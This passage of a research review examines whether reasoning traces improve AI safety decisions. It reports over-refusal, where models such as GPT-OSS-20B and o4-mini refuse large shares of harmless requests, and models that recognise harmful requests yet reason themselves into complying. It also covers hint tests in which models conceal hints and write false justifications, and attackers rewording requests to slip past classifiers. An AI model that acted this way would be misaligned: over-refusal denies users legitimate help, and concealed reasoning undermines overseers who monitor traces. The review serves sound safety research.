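This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split four to four. Eight coin flips would average 0.875, because they usually don't split evenly. For all four models, the average was already below 0.2 with the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further as more of the trace was included. Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the trace mostly continues in the direction set by its opening.

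This argument has a gap. In a related test, the researchers made the models answer as soon as the trace was cut. If they did the same here, agreement among the eight answers shows that the model leaned firmly one way at that point, but not that it would have made the same decision after the full trace. A model could lean firmly towards helping after 20% of the trace and firmly towards refusing at the end, and the measure would be close to zero both times. The related test suggests that some decisions did change, because most of the models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests when the trace was cut later.

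Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ran a similar experiment and drew almost the opposite conclusion. They gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and a grader scored how fully each answer complied. They then compared the spread of scores across all 25 answers to a prompt with the spread among the five answers that shared a trace. If every answer after one trace is a refusal and every answer after another fully complies, the overall spread is large but the spread within each trace is zero, which means the trace determined the outcome.

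Fixing the trace reduced the spread in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among answers following the same trace was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the trace almost completely determined the outcome. Both groups found that answers following the same trace agree. Ri and colleagues infer that later reasoning changes little, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compare different traces and infer that the trace matters. Both can be right if most requests get the same response whatever the model writes in the trace, and the responses to a minority depend on what it happens to write early on. Cutting the trace at 20% can't separate a decision made before the trace from one made in its first few sentences.

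For this minority of prompts, Yamaguchi and colleagues regenerated the trace from successively later sentences. With R1-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On one request about identity theft, the model nearly always complied if it opened as though it were working on the problem for itself, and it refused if it opened by noting that someone was asking for this. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-7B, which had learned from the same teacher. The outcome therefore depended on the trace but hardly on deliberation, since the model had not yet considered anything. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome was determined more gradually over the trace, which is closer to what one would expect of a model that weighs a request as it writes.

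### The same models with thinking on and off

Ri and colleagues also directly compared answers with thinking on and off. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each setting and took the majority outcome. The majority outcome was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Thinking changed the decision on up to 30% of prompts, whereas it should change almost none if it only produced excuses for decisions already made. But the changes did not amount to better judgement. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to have higher attack success and lower over-refusal, while GPT-OSS-20B had lower attack success and higher over-refusal. No model clearly improved on both, although Phi-4-Reasoning came close on a more lenient measure that counted small shifts. Forcing the models to think past their normal stopping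 point made little further difference.

GPT-OSS-20B's result conflicts with o1's, where more reasoning improved resistance to jailbreaks without a visible increase in over-refusal. The difference may be due to model size, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller, or to the prompts. Ri and colleagues chose harmless prompts that were hard to recognise as harmless. With thinking on, GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of them, compared with 8% of the easier questions in XSTest. An easy test could therefore miss an increase in over-refusal that a harder one would reveal.

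The comparison may also underestimate direct answering, because some of these models were trained to write a trace every time. A model trained to answer directly might do better.

### Changes of mind that change nothing

Traces about dangerous requests often alternate between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply. For example, the model may write that the request could hurt someone, then that the information is public, then that it should be careful. To find out whether these switches affect the answer, Ri and colleagues took four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three other AI models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once.

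For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers from each cut. A model might refuse in 97 of 100 answers before it starts to argue for helping and in 96 of 100 afterwards, in which case the switch barely changed the outcome. Between 71% and 92% of the switches, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers were already going the same way.

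The rest did affect the answer, and 87% to 98% of them moved it in the direction the text suggested. Real changes of mind are uncommon in these models but do happen. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, and samples of 100 answers can miss small shifts.

### Retesting the defences

The last part of the study retested nine defences meant to make models reason more carefully about safety. Six of them, including STAR-1, ThinkSafe and RAPO from the previous section, train the model further. The other three add text to the trace while the model is running. The simplest of these, SafePath, starts every trace with the words "Let's think about safety first."

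None of the nine improved both rates on any of the four models. The table shows four of the nine on two models. The "gap" is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, calculated here from the two published rates. A perfect model would score 100, and one that refuses both kinds equally often would score 0.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Over-refusal | Gap | GPT-OSS-20B: attack success | Over-refusal | Gap |
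|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7 | 26.5% | 44.9% | 29 |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 18 | 22.5% | 48.8% | 29 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 14 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 14 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 25 | 18.8% | 52.3% | 29 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 30 | 44.0% | 67.5% | −12 |

These over-refusal rates are far higher than those in the papers that introduced the defences. ThinkSafe reports that Qwen3-8B refused 1.2% of harmless questions after training with its method, compared with 44.6% here. The original papers used easier questions, which is probably the main reason for the difference, although Ri and colleagues also trained their own version of each model.

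They conclude that the defences mostly trade compliance for over-refusal. This is clearly true of GPT-OSS-20B, where SafePath and ThinkSafe left the gap unchanged and the other two damaged a model that OpenAI had already trained to reason about its rules. The conclusion is a little harsh for Qwen3-8B, where RAPO and ThinkSafe each beat STAR-1 on both rates, so some defences teach a model to discriminate better than others. The wider gaps don't prove better judgement, because a model that complies with almost everything starts with a gap near zero, and making it more cautious will widen the gap.

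None of the methods consistently increased the trace's influence on the answer. The three that add text to the trace usually reduced the number of switches, including those that affected the answer. ThinkSafe also reduced switches. STAR-1 kept roughly the same number of switches that affected the answer and made the outcome harder to predict from the first token.

Ri and colleagues studied only whether models refuse or comply, not deception, privacy, long conversations or the quality of partly helpful replies. Their main models were moderate in size. Qwen3-32B showed a similar early signal, but it is still far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

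### Models that reason themselves into complying

Three of the four models became more compliant with thinking on. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes one way this can happen. The study tested open models that had been given extra training in reasoning about maths, science or code, with no safety content. On the openly harmful requests in StrongREJECT, attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. The study did not test over-refusal.

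In many of the traces, the model identifies the request as harmful, then assumes that the user has a legitimate reason or that the situation is hypothetical, and answers. Traces like this accompanied between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Three of the models could still recognize dangerous requests, labeling 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when Yong and Bach asked directly whether each one was safe.

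The comparison is between models before and after reasoning training, so it doesn't show what the trained models would have done with thinking off. The training itself may have made them more compliant. In one model, an internal measure of willingness to comply was already much higher at the end of the prompt, before the trace began. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the likely outcome can be detected early. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training raised that model's refusal rate on harmful requests above 95%.

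A model is sometimes right to suppose an innocent reason for a request, as with the painkiller question, which is more likely to come from a worried parent than from someone planning an overdose. This habit lowers over-refusal when the request is innocent and raises attack success when it isn't, a pattern Ri and colleagues saw in three of their models. To reduce both over-refusal and attack success, the model has to look for evidence of the innocent reason as well as imagine one.

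DeepSeek's distilled models show how much harm an untrained trace can do. Jiang and colleagues forced these models to answer directly by inserting an empty trace. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

| Model | StrongREJECT, thinking on | StrongREJECT, thinking off | WildJailbreak, thinking on | WildJailbreak, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 63.6% | 0.3% | 50.4% | 10.8% |
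| R1-8B | 53.4% | 0.3% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| R1-70B | 44.7% | 0.3% | 32.8% | 1.2% |

All of these prompts were harmful, so the test can't show whether turning thinking off also made the models useless for borderline requests. But the fall from 64% to 0.3% on clearly harmful requests means that the model could refuse them without reasoning, and that its reasoning made it less likely to do so.

Most of the models also became safer when the researchers forced them to think for much longer than usual. R1-70B's share of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 44.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because the model had more chances to detect that the trace was leading to an unsafe answer. R1-7B's share fell only from 63.6% to 57.8%.

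### Size, training and what the model does with its trace

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on 1,128 harmful requests, with thinking turned on and off, and graded each answer for how risky it was and how practical it would be to carry out. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, thinking made answers riskier. In mid-sized models, it made answers less risky and less practical, and the models refused more often. In the largest, with 235 billion parameters, answers became riskier again.

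Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to a tendency to help that grows with ability. The largest model often recast a harmful aim as a reasonable premise and then gave usable instructions. But the models also differ in training. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B learned by imitating the 235-billion-parameter model and skipped the reinforcement learning that the larger one went through, so the pattern could come from training as much as from scale. The study also included no harmless requests, so it could not show whether the mid-sized models' higher refusal rate came with more over-refusal.

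*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, measured both. It scored 18 models on the same gap as above, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless but sensitive ones from OR-Bench. Five pairs of models each match a reasoning model with a related model that answers directly.

| Reasoning model | Direct-answer model | Gap with reasoning | Gap without | Difference |
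|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 71 | 54 | +17 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 74 | 72 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 65 | −13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 43 | 65 | −22 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 47 | 83 | −36 |

The researchers treat the QwQ and Gemini differences as too small to distinguish from chance. o4-mini refused more of the harmful requests than GPT-4.1 Mini (96% versus 90%), but it also refused far more of the harmless ones (49% versus about 7%). Attack success alone makes o4-mini look like one of the safest models because it doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

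Most of these pairs are different models, so their differences can't be attributed to the trace alone. The two versions of Qwen3 235B share a base model and come closest to a comparison of one model with thinking on and off. The direct version did better by about 7 percentage points on harmful requests and 15 on harmless ones. In 79% of the thinking version's mistakes, the model had treated the decision as difficult and reasoned through it in the trace, so carelessness doesn't explain most of them.

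The researchers also sorted 2,844 traces by how the model handled the decision. When the model weighed whether to help, it was right on 81% of harmful requests and 81% of harmless ones. When it treated the decision as obvious, it was right on 61% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones. A model that notices nothing wrong with a harmful request will naturally treat the decision as obvious and comply, so the lack of weighing may result from the mistake rather than cause it. The figures therefore don't establish that weighing the decision makes models safer.

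To test whether models' judgement depends on their reasoning traces, researchers told seven reasoning models to answer without step-by-step reasoning, but five reasoned anyway. For the two that complied, the gap fell from 45 to 22 for o4-mini but only from 54 to 52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So o4-mini may depend on its trace, even though it does worse than a related model that never uses one, while Gemini's judgement seems to hold without one. Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model's reliance on its trace depends on how its developer trained it.

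### Anthropic's own comparisons

Developers can compare the two modes on models whose internals outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 compares them on plain harmful requests in several languages. The table shows how often each model responded harmlessly.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.92% | 98.94% |
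| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.59% | 99.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.27% | 99.65% |

Thinking reduced harmful responses in all three models by more than the margin of error. The gains look small because the models already refused nearly everything, but Opus 4's rate of harmful responses fell by about half, from 2.1% to 1.1%, and Sonnet 3.7's fell by four-fifths. Anthropic reports that the remaining failures were mostly requests whose harmful purpose was easy to miss, which the model treated as harmless despite the worrying context. The models hardly needed a trace to refuse the blunt requests that made up most of the test.

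These figures cover only harmful requests. Anthropic separately tested both modes on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. A gain of one percentage point in safety would not be worthwhile if over-refusal rose by several points.

Opus 4 is now an old model, and its successor, Opus 5.5, doesn't allow the same comparison because its thinking can't be turned off. Anthropic's October 2026 summary of Claude Haiku 5.5 gives results for coding agents but doesn't separate thinking on from thinking off (Anthropic, 2026). The model refused 84.3% of harmful requests, such as writing malware, and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted security work. The gap in refusal rates between the two kinds of request is about 83 points, far wider than any in Ri and colleagues' table, though the requests were different. A current small model can therefore do well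 on both measures, but these results don't show how much its reasoning trace contributes.

### Which requests benefit

The clearest gains from reasoning came where the model had a detailed rule to apply. On requests that fall under OpenAI's exception for translating or summarising text the user has supplied, GPT-4o responded correctly 28% of the time and o1 89%. On XSTest, o1's lead was only five points. The two models also differ in their training, but better training alone would not obviously produce such a large gain on one test and such a small one on the other. Applying an exception takes at least two steps, since the model must recognise the prohibited content and then see why the prohibition doesn't hold.

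Reasoning should also help with encoded requests for a similar reason, since the model has to decode them first. It should also help with prompts that combine several tricks, where o1 improved with more reasoning. None of these studies turned thinking off to see how many encoded requests a model could recognise without it, so the argument relies on o1's results and on the limits of a single pass. But a model that can't decode a message without a trace can't follow the hidden instructions either, so its failure to recognise the request may be harmless.

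Reasoning at deployment helps least with plain refusals. Without a reasoning trace, distilled DeepSeek models refused almost every StrongREJECT request, and Claude models refused about 98% of Anthropic's requests. Everyday conversations may not need reasoning either. When the 18-model study used 50 prompts from real conversations instead of adversarial ones, every model had a gap of at least 68 points, and the difference between reasoning and direct-answer models was small.

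Long agent tasks are the least studied and could matter most, because small errors add up. If an agent faced 50 independent decisions about harmful requests and failed at Opus 4's rates, the chance of at least one failure would be 65% with thinking off and 41% with thinking on. A difference of one percentage point per decision would grow to 24 points. Real decisions are not independent, and most steps in a task pose no danger. The safety problem may also lie in how several ordinary-looking steps fit together, which is harder to recognise than a blunt request. That is a good reason to expect a trace to help, but none of these on-off comparisons tested whether it does.

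## What reasoning costs in money and time

A developer pays for safety training data once but pays for reasoning at deployment on every request, even though most requests are harmless. With enough traffic, the running cost exceeds the cost of the data. How soon this happens depends on trace length and model prices. Reasoning also delays each response, which for some products matters more than the money.

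### The break-even point

Let D be the cost of producing the training data, t the number of reasoning tokens per request, and p the price per token. Reasoning at deployment has cost as much as the data after

N = D / (t × p)

requests.

Suppose a developer wants a training dataset of 30 million tokens, about the size of one of Anthropic's sets of honeypot transcripts, and generates 150 million tokens to allow for rewrites and rejected examples. At $10 per million tokens, the data costs $1,500. A 300-token trace at deployment costs $0.003, so traces for 500,000 requests cost as much as the data. A service that handles a million requests a day would reach that number in twelve hours.

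The strongest models now cost four times as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list both show $40 per million output tokens, for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra respectively. But if the same model writes the data and answers users at the same price per token, that price appears in both D and p and cancels out, leaving a break-even point of 150 million tokens divided by 300.

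The cost comparison between producing training data and reasoning at deployment changes when the two are priced differently. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50% discount on large jobs that can wait, which suits data generation but not live answers. A developer can also use an expensive model to write the data and a cheap one to serve users. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20.

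| Model that writes the data | Model that answers users | Data | One 300-token trace | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | $6,000 | $0.012 | 500,000 requests |
| Fable 5.2 at half price | Fable 5.2 | $3,000 | $0.012 | 250,000 requests |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | $6,000 | $0.006 | 1 million requests |
| Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 | $6,000 | $0.00015 | 40 million requests |

These figures include only the tokens that the models write. If the model also reads one token for every token it drafts, the data costs another $1,200 at Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens.

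The calculation also leaves out training compute, engineering and evaluation. Fine-tuning on a dataset of this size is probably cheap. OpenAI still lists a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, an old model, and at that rate one pass over 30 million tokens would cost $750. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to keep generating new answers for scoring. Staff time is likely to be the largest item. If engineering and evaluation cost $200,000, another illustrative figure, the break-even point in the first example rises from 500,000 requests to about 67 million.

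A bigger problem is that the formula treats data and reasoning as alternatives, when a developer often needs both. DeepSeek's small reasoning models complied with many harmful requests until researchers gave them safety training, so a developer still has to pay for the data when a model reasons. Leaving out the trace saves money only if the direct answers are good enough. The break-even point shows how soon the running cost exceeds the cost of the data, but to decide whether to keep the trace, a developer has to compare the running cost with the harm the trace prevents.

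### Long tasks and short answers

Safety reasoning adds little to the length of a response when the model is already reasoning about the task. In Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote about 7,000 tokens per maths problem on average. The short safety traces that GPT-4o wrote in the experiments on risky reasoning patterns averaged 155 tokens. Adding one to a 7,000-token response would make it about 2% longer.

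The proportions are very different for a short answer. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide, thinking accounts for 312 of 348 output tokens and the answer for about 36. At Fable 5.2's price, that response costs about 1.4 cents, compared with about 0.14 cents without the thinking.

In a conversation, the customer may also pay for a trace more than once. Anthropic charges for earlier traces that remain in the model's input, and on some models it keeps all of them by default. Rereading a 300-token trace costs $0.0024 at Fable 5.2's full input price, a fifth of what it cost to write. With prompt caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed for reuse, rereading the trace costs $0.00006.

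A developer might cap the output length to limit cost. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking counts towards the limit, so a request with a low limit can stop before the model has written any of its answer. Telling the model to answer directly doesn't prevent this on Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) measured how a tight token limit affects accuracy. They made a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model skip its reasoning trace by giving it a ready-made thinking section containing only a statement that the thinking was finished. With about 700 tokens per problem on a set of competition maths questions, the model scored 51.3% without its usual trace and 28.9% with it. The score with the trace was lower because the model often had to answer before the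 trace was complete. If a product limits the model to a few hundred tokens, a model that answers directly may do better than a reasoning model that gets cut off. The study did not include safety decisions.

### The delay

At an illustrative 60 tokens a second, a 300-token trace delays the answer by 5 seconds. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, which makes the delay 5.7 seconds. Most chat products show an answer as the model writes it, so a user who would otherwise start reading almost at once has to wait for the whole trace.

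A five-second pause for reasoning is hardly noticeable in a coding task that takes an hour, but in a spoken conversation it is long enough for the other person to wonder whether the call has dropped. A voice assistant can fill the pause with a phrase such as "let me check", but not before every reply.

Customers can pay more for faster output. Anthropic's fast mode runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* describes running GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, which would cut the delay for a 300-token trace to 0.4 seconds. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, so the same trace would cost 3.6 cents at first and 7.2 cents later.

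Another option is to have the model write several direct answers at once and pick the best. Ma and colleagues found that this could match ordinary thinking on some tasks with as little as a ninth of the delay. On formal proofs, where software can check every answer, it also used a quarter of the tokens. Without such a check, they chose the answer in which the model was most confident. That looks risky for safety decisions, because attacks succeeded more often when Pathmanathan and Huang chose the most confident of eight responses to harmful requests.

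### Putting the specification in every prompt

A developer could avoid producing training data by placing the safety specification in each prompt. OpenAI's detailed policies were 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long per topic. The table shows the cost of reading them at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million with prompt caching.

| Text in the prompt | Cost per request without caching | Cost per request with caching |
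|---|---|---|
| One policy of 5,000 tokens | $0.04 | $0.001 |
| One policy of 10,000 tokens | $0.08 | $0.002 |
| Ten policies of 10,000 tokens | $0.80 | $0.02 |

Without caching, putting one short policy in the prompt costs more than three times as much as a 300-token trace. With caching, one policy costs much less than the trace, and ten policies cost somewhat more than it. Caching has made including policies much cheaper for a busy service because every user's prompt can begin with the same stored text.

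Caching saves less money for a service with little traffic. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. With five-minute storage, a 10,000-token policy costs $0.10 instead of $0.08 if only one request arrives in that time. If two arrive, they cost $0.102 together instead of $0.16.

Input length is also less of an obstacle than it was. Guan and colleagues could not fit the detailed policies for every topic into their model's input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists an input limit of 1.05 million tokens, enough for a hundred policies of 10,000 tokens each, although the input price doubles for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

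Caching makes it cheaper for the model to read policies in its prompt, but the developer still pays for the reasoning the model writes about them, which may be the larger cost. The model may also follow the rules less well than one trained on them, as it did in OpenAI's tests. The main advantage of keeping rules in the prompt is that a developer can change them within minutes.

### Letting the model decide when to think

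Anthropic's adaptive thinking lets the model skip the trace when a request doesn't need one. Customers influence this decision by choosing one of five effort levels. At "low", the model skips thinking on simple tasks. At "medium", it may skip thinking on simple queries. At "high", it almost always thinks, and at the top two levels it always does. Fable 5.2 defaults to "high" and Opus 5.5 to "medium". Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, lists four models on low effort as the quickest to finish a task.

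Zhang, Ruan and colleagues measured how much adaptive thinking can save. They used reinforcement learning to train two small DeepSeek models whose responses always began with a statement that the thinking was finished, though the models could still write out their working in the answer. The researchers rewarded each correct answer and subtracted a length penalty only when the model got enough of its attempts at a problem right, which in the main experiment meant all of them. The rule therefore didn't reward shorter work on problems the model still got wrong.

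Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the smaller model wrote about a third less and lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy across five maths tests. The larger model, with seven billion parameters, wrote about a quarter less and lost 0.6 points. The savings came mostly from easy problems. On GSM8K, the larger model's average response fell from 1,732 tokens to 243, and its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 91.0%. It wrote out extra reasoning on only 0.3% of these questions. On AIME, a hard maths competition, it did so on 81.5% of the problems, and its responses got only 8% shorter. Telling the larger model not to think, without this training, lowered its average accuracy from 77.0% to 59.3%.

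The training also raised the share of harmless responses on safety tests by up to 21.7%. This doesn't show that the models learned when a dangerous request needs more thought. DeepSeek's small models were already much safer with thinking off, and a model can also produce more harmless responses by refusing more often.

With adaptive thinking, the model decides whether to reason before it has worked through the request, so a dangerous request that looks simple may not get a trace. This weakness matters more for safety than for maths. In the study of 18 models, even models that wrote traces often misjudged harmful requests when they treated the decision as obvious. Anthropic advises customers to compare answer quality before and after changing how often the model thinks. For safety decisions, that comparison should include harmful requests that look ordinary.

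Changing the effort level during a conversation can also be expensive because the stored text no longer matches. In Anthropic's demonstration, switching from high to medium effort made the system store 3,546 tokens again. On Fable 5.2, the same switch in a 100,000-token conversation would cost about $1.00, compared with $0.02 for reading the stored text. Anthropic recommends keeping one effort level for the whole conversation and adding a sentence to the newest message if it needs more thought.

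### Sending only some requests to reasoning

Instead of relying on the model's own judgement, a developer can have a cheap classifier read every request and send the suspicious ones to a model that reasons. Let c be the cost of running the classifier once and q the fraction of requests it flags. The expected cost per request, on top of the answer itself, is

c + q × t × p.

Suppose Haiku 5.5 is the classifier and reads 500 tokens of instructions and request, which costs $0.00005. If it flags 5% of requests and each of those gets a 300-token trace from Fable 5.2, the expected cost per request is $0.00065. A million requests then cost $650, compared with $12,000 if all of them get a trace. Users whose requests are not flagged wait only for the classifier, which can be very quick. Duan and colleagues' single-pass decision models answered a typical query in 0.06 or 0.11 seconds, depending on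 size.

The classifier will miss some requests that needed reasoning. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of those that the classifier misses, Δ the extra chance that the model gives a harmful response when it answers directly, and L the cost of one harmful response. Misses then add

h × m × Δ × L

to the expected cost per request.

Claude Opus 4 responded harmfully to plain harmful requests about one percentage point more often with thinking off. Suppose Δ has that value, 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier misses a tenth of these. Giving every request a trace prevents about ten harmful responses and costs $12,000, while routing prevents nine of them and costs $650. Preventing the tenth costs another $11,350, so routing is the better choice unless avoiding one more harmful response is worth at least that much. It would clearly be worth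 that much to avoid giving useful help with a biological weapon, but not to avoid telling a rude joke.

The weakest assumption here is that the missed requests are typical. A cheap classifier probably misses encoded and heavily disguised requests, and reasoning is likely to help most with those. If direct answers to the missed requests are harmful 50 percentage points more often than reasoned ones, the misses cause 50 harmful responses per million requests instead of one. Preventing each one would then cost only about $227. An attacker can also keep rewording a request until the classifier passes it, then reuse that wording.

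False alarms are less serious. In the same example, about 98% of the flagged requests are harmless, but flagging one adds only a trace and a few seconds. A developer can therefore set the classifier to flag anything doubtful. But flagging a request can make the response worse if the model's direct answers are safer than its reasoned ones, as they were for several of the open models in the previous section.

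Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.2 send many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A flagged request therefore gets a weaker model instead of more reasoning. This limits what a successful attacker can learn, but it makes false alarms more harmful, because a biologist with an innocent question gets a worse answer. The fallback model also can't read Fable 5.2's earlier traces and has to continue the conversation without them. Researchers whose work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards.

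Quick decisions don't always save time on long tasks. In Duan and colleagues' customer-service test, the fast model Jev shortened the typical task but made the slowest tasks take longer.

### A separate model that reasons about policy

A separate model can also do the reasoning, so that the model that talks to the user can answer directly. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the release of two such models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A developer gives one of them a written policy and a piece of content, such as a user's message or another model's answer. The safeguard model writes a trace and then decides whether the content breaks the policy. Because it reads the policy each time, the developer can change the rules without retraining it.

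OpenAI based the two models on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. OpenAI sometimes runs the review while the user is receiving the answer and intervenes if it finds a problem. This removes the delay, but the user may see part of a harmful answer before OpenAI intervenes. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmful requests the fast classifiers miss, so outsiders can't determine m for this system.

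Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. Monitoring the main model's own traces would be a further expense.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once and counted a decision as correct only if the model was right about every policy.

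| Model | Right on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

This scoring is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get only 47%. The 20-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-5, and much better than the model OpenAI built it from. All six models in the table can reason, so the improvement over the original gpt-oss models came from training on this kind of judgement. A small reviewer trained this way can therefore replace a much more expensive general model.

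A safety classifier may not need to reason at all. OpenAI found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and such classifiers are faster and cheaper to run. But collecting the labels takes time, and developers must retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes. OpenAI therefore recommends the reasoning model for new or changing risks, for subtle policies, and for developers who have few examples.

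## Whether a reasoning trace records the judgement that drove the answer

A reasoning trace appears to explain the model's decision. People who read traces to check a model's conduct need that explanation to be accurate. Developers who only want to train another model on the traces may not need it to be, because a sound argument can be worth learning from even if it played no part in the original decision.

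### Four properties that can come apart

Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects what determined the answer, but this definition combines several properties. The painkiller question from earlier illustrates four of them.

- A trace is readable if a person can follow it. "There is no sign of distress, so I can give the printed limit" is readable.
- It influences the answer if changing the trace would change the answer. Suppose someone replaces that sentence with "this person may be in crisis", and the model then offers a helpline instead of a dose.
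- It names what mattered if it mentions the factor that tipped the decision. If the model answered because the user claimed to be a nurse, the trace has to mention the claim.
- It is complete if it mentions every factor that affected the answer, perhaps including the user's spelling and the brand of painkiller.

No reasoning trace records every influence on the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that this would mean transcribing the model's whole internal computation. They ask only that a trace mention the key factors.

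A trace can have any of the other three properties without the rest. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a readable trace that probably had little influence. DeepSeek-R1 was asked about the term "New World Order", and its internal activity pointed to answer B with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. A trace can also influence the answer without naming what mattered, if a suggestion in the prompt changes the reasoning but the model never mentions it. Or a trace can name a factor that made no difference, if the model works out the answer by itself and then remarks that an expert quoted in the prompt agrees.

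A trace can also be a correct argument that the model didn't use to reach its answer, like a proof that a student copies out after guessing the result. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends assessing a trace's validity as well as its faithfulness.

### Hint tests

The best-known test of faithfulness plants a factor in the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, before reasoning models existed, and found that models' explanations left out suggestions that had changed their answers. The current version has four steps:

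1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic ran this test in April 2025. Exame (2026) reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. These models mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time and often wrote false justifications for their answers.

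*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the basic test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts, or 29%. The trace acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, but the rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not explain the differences. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

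These higher figures don't show that newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made models more likely to mention them. The hosted version of R1 may also have changed, and the two studies measured acknowledgement differently.

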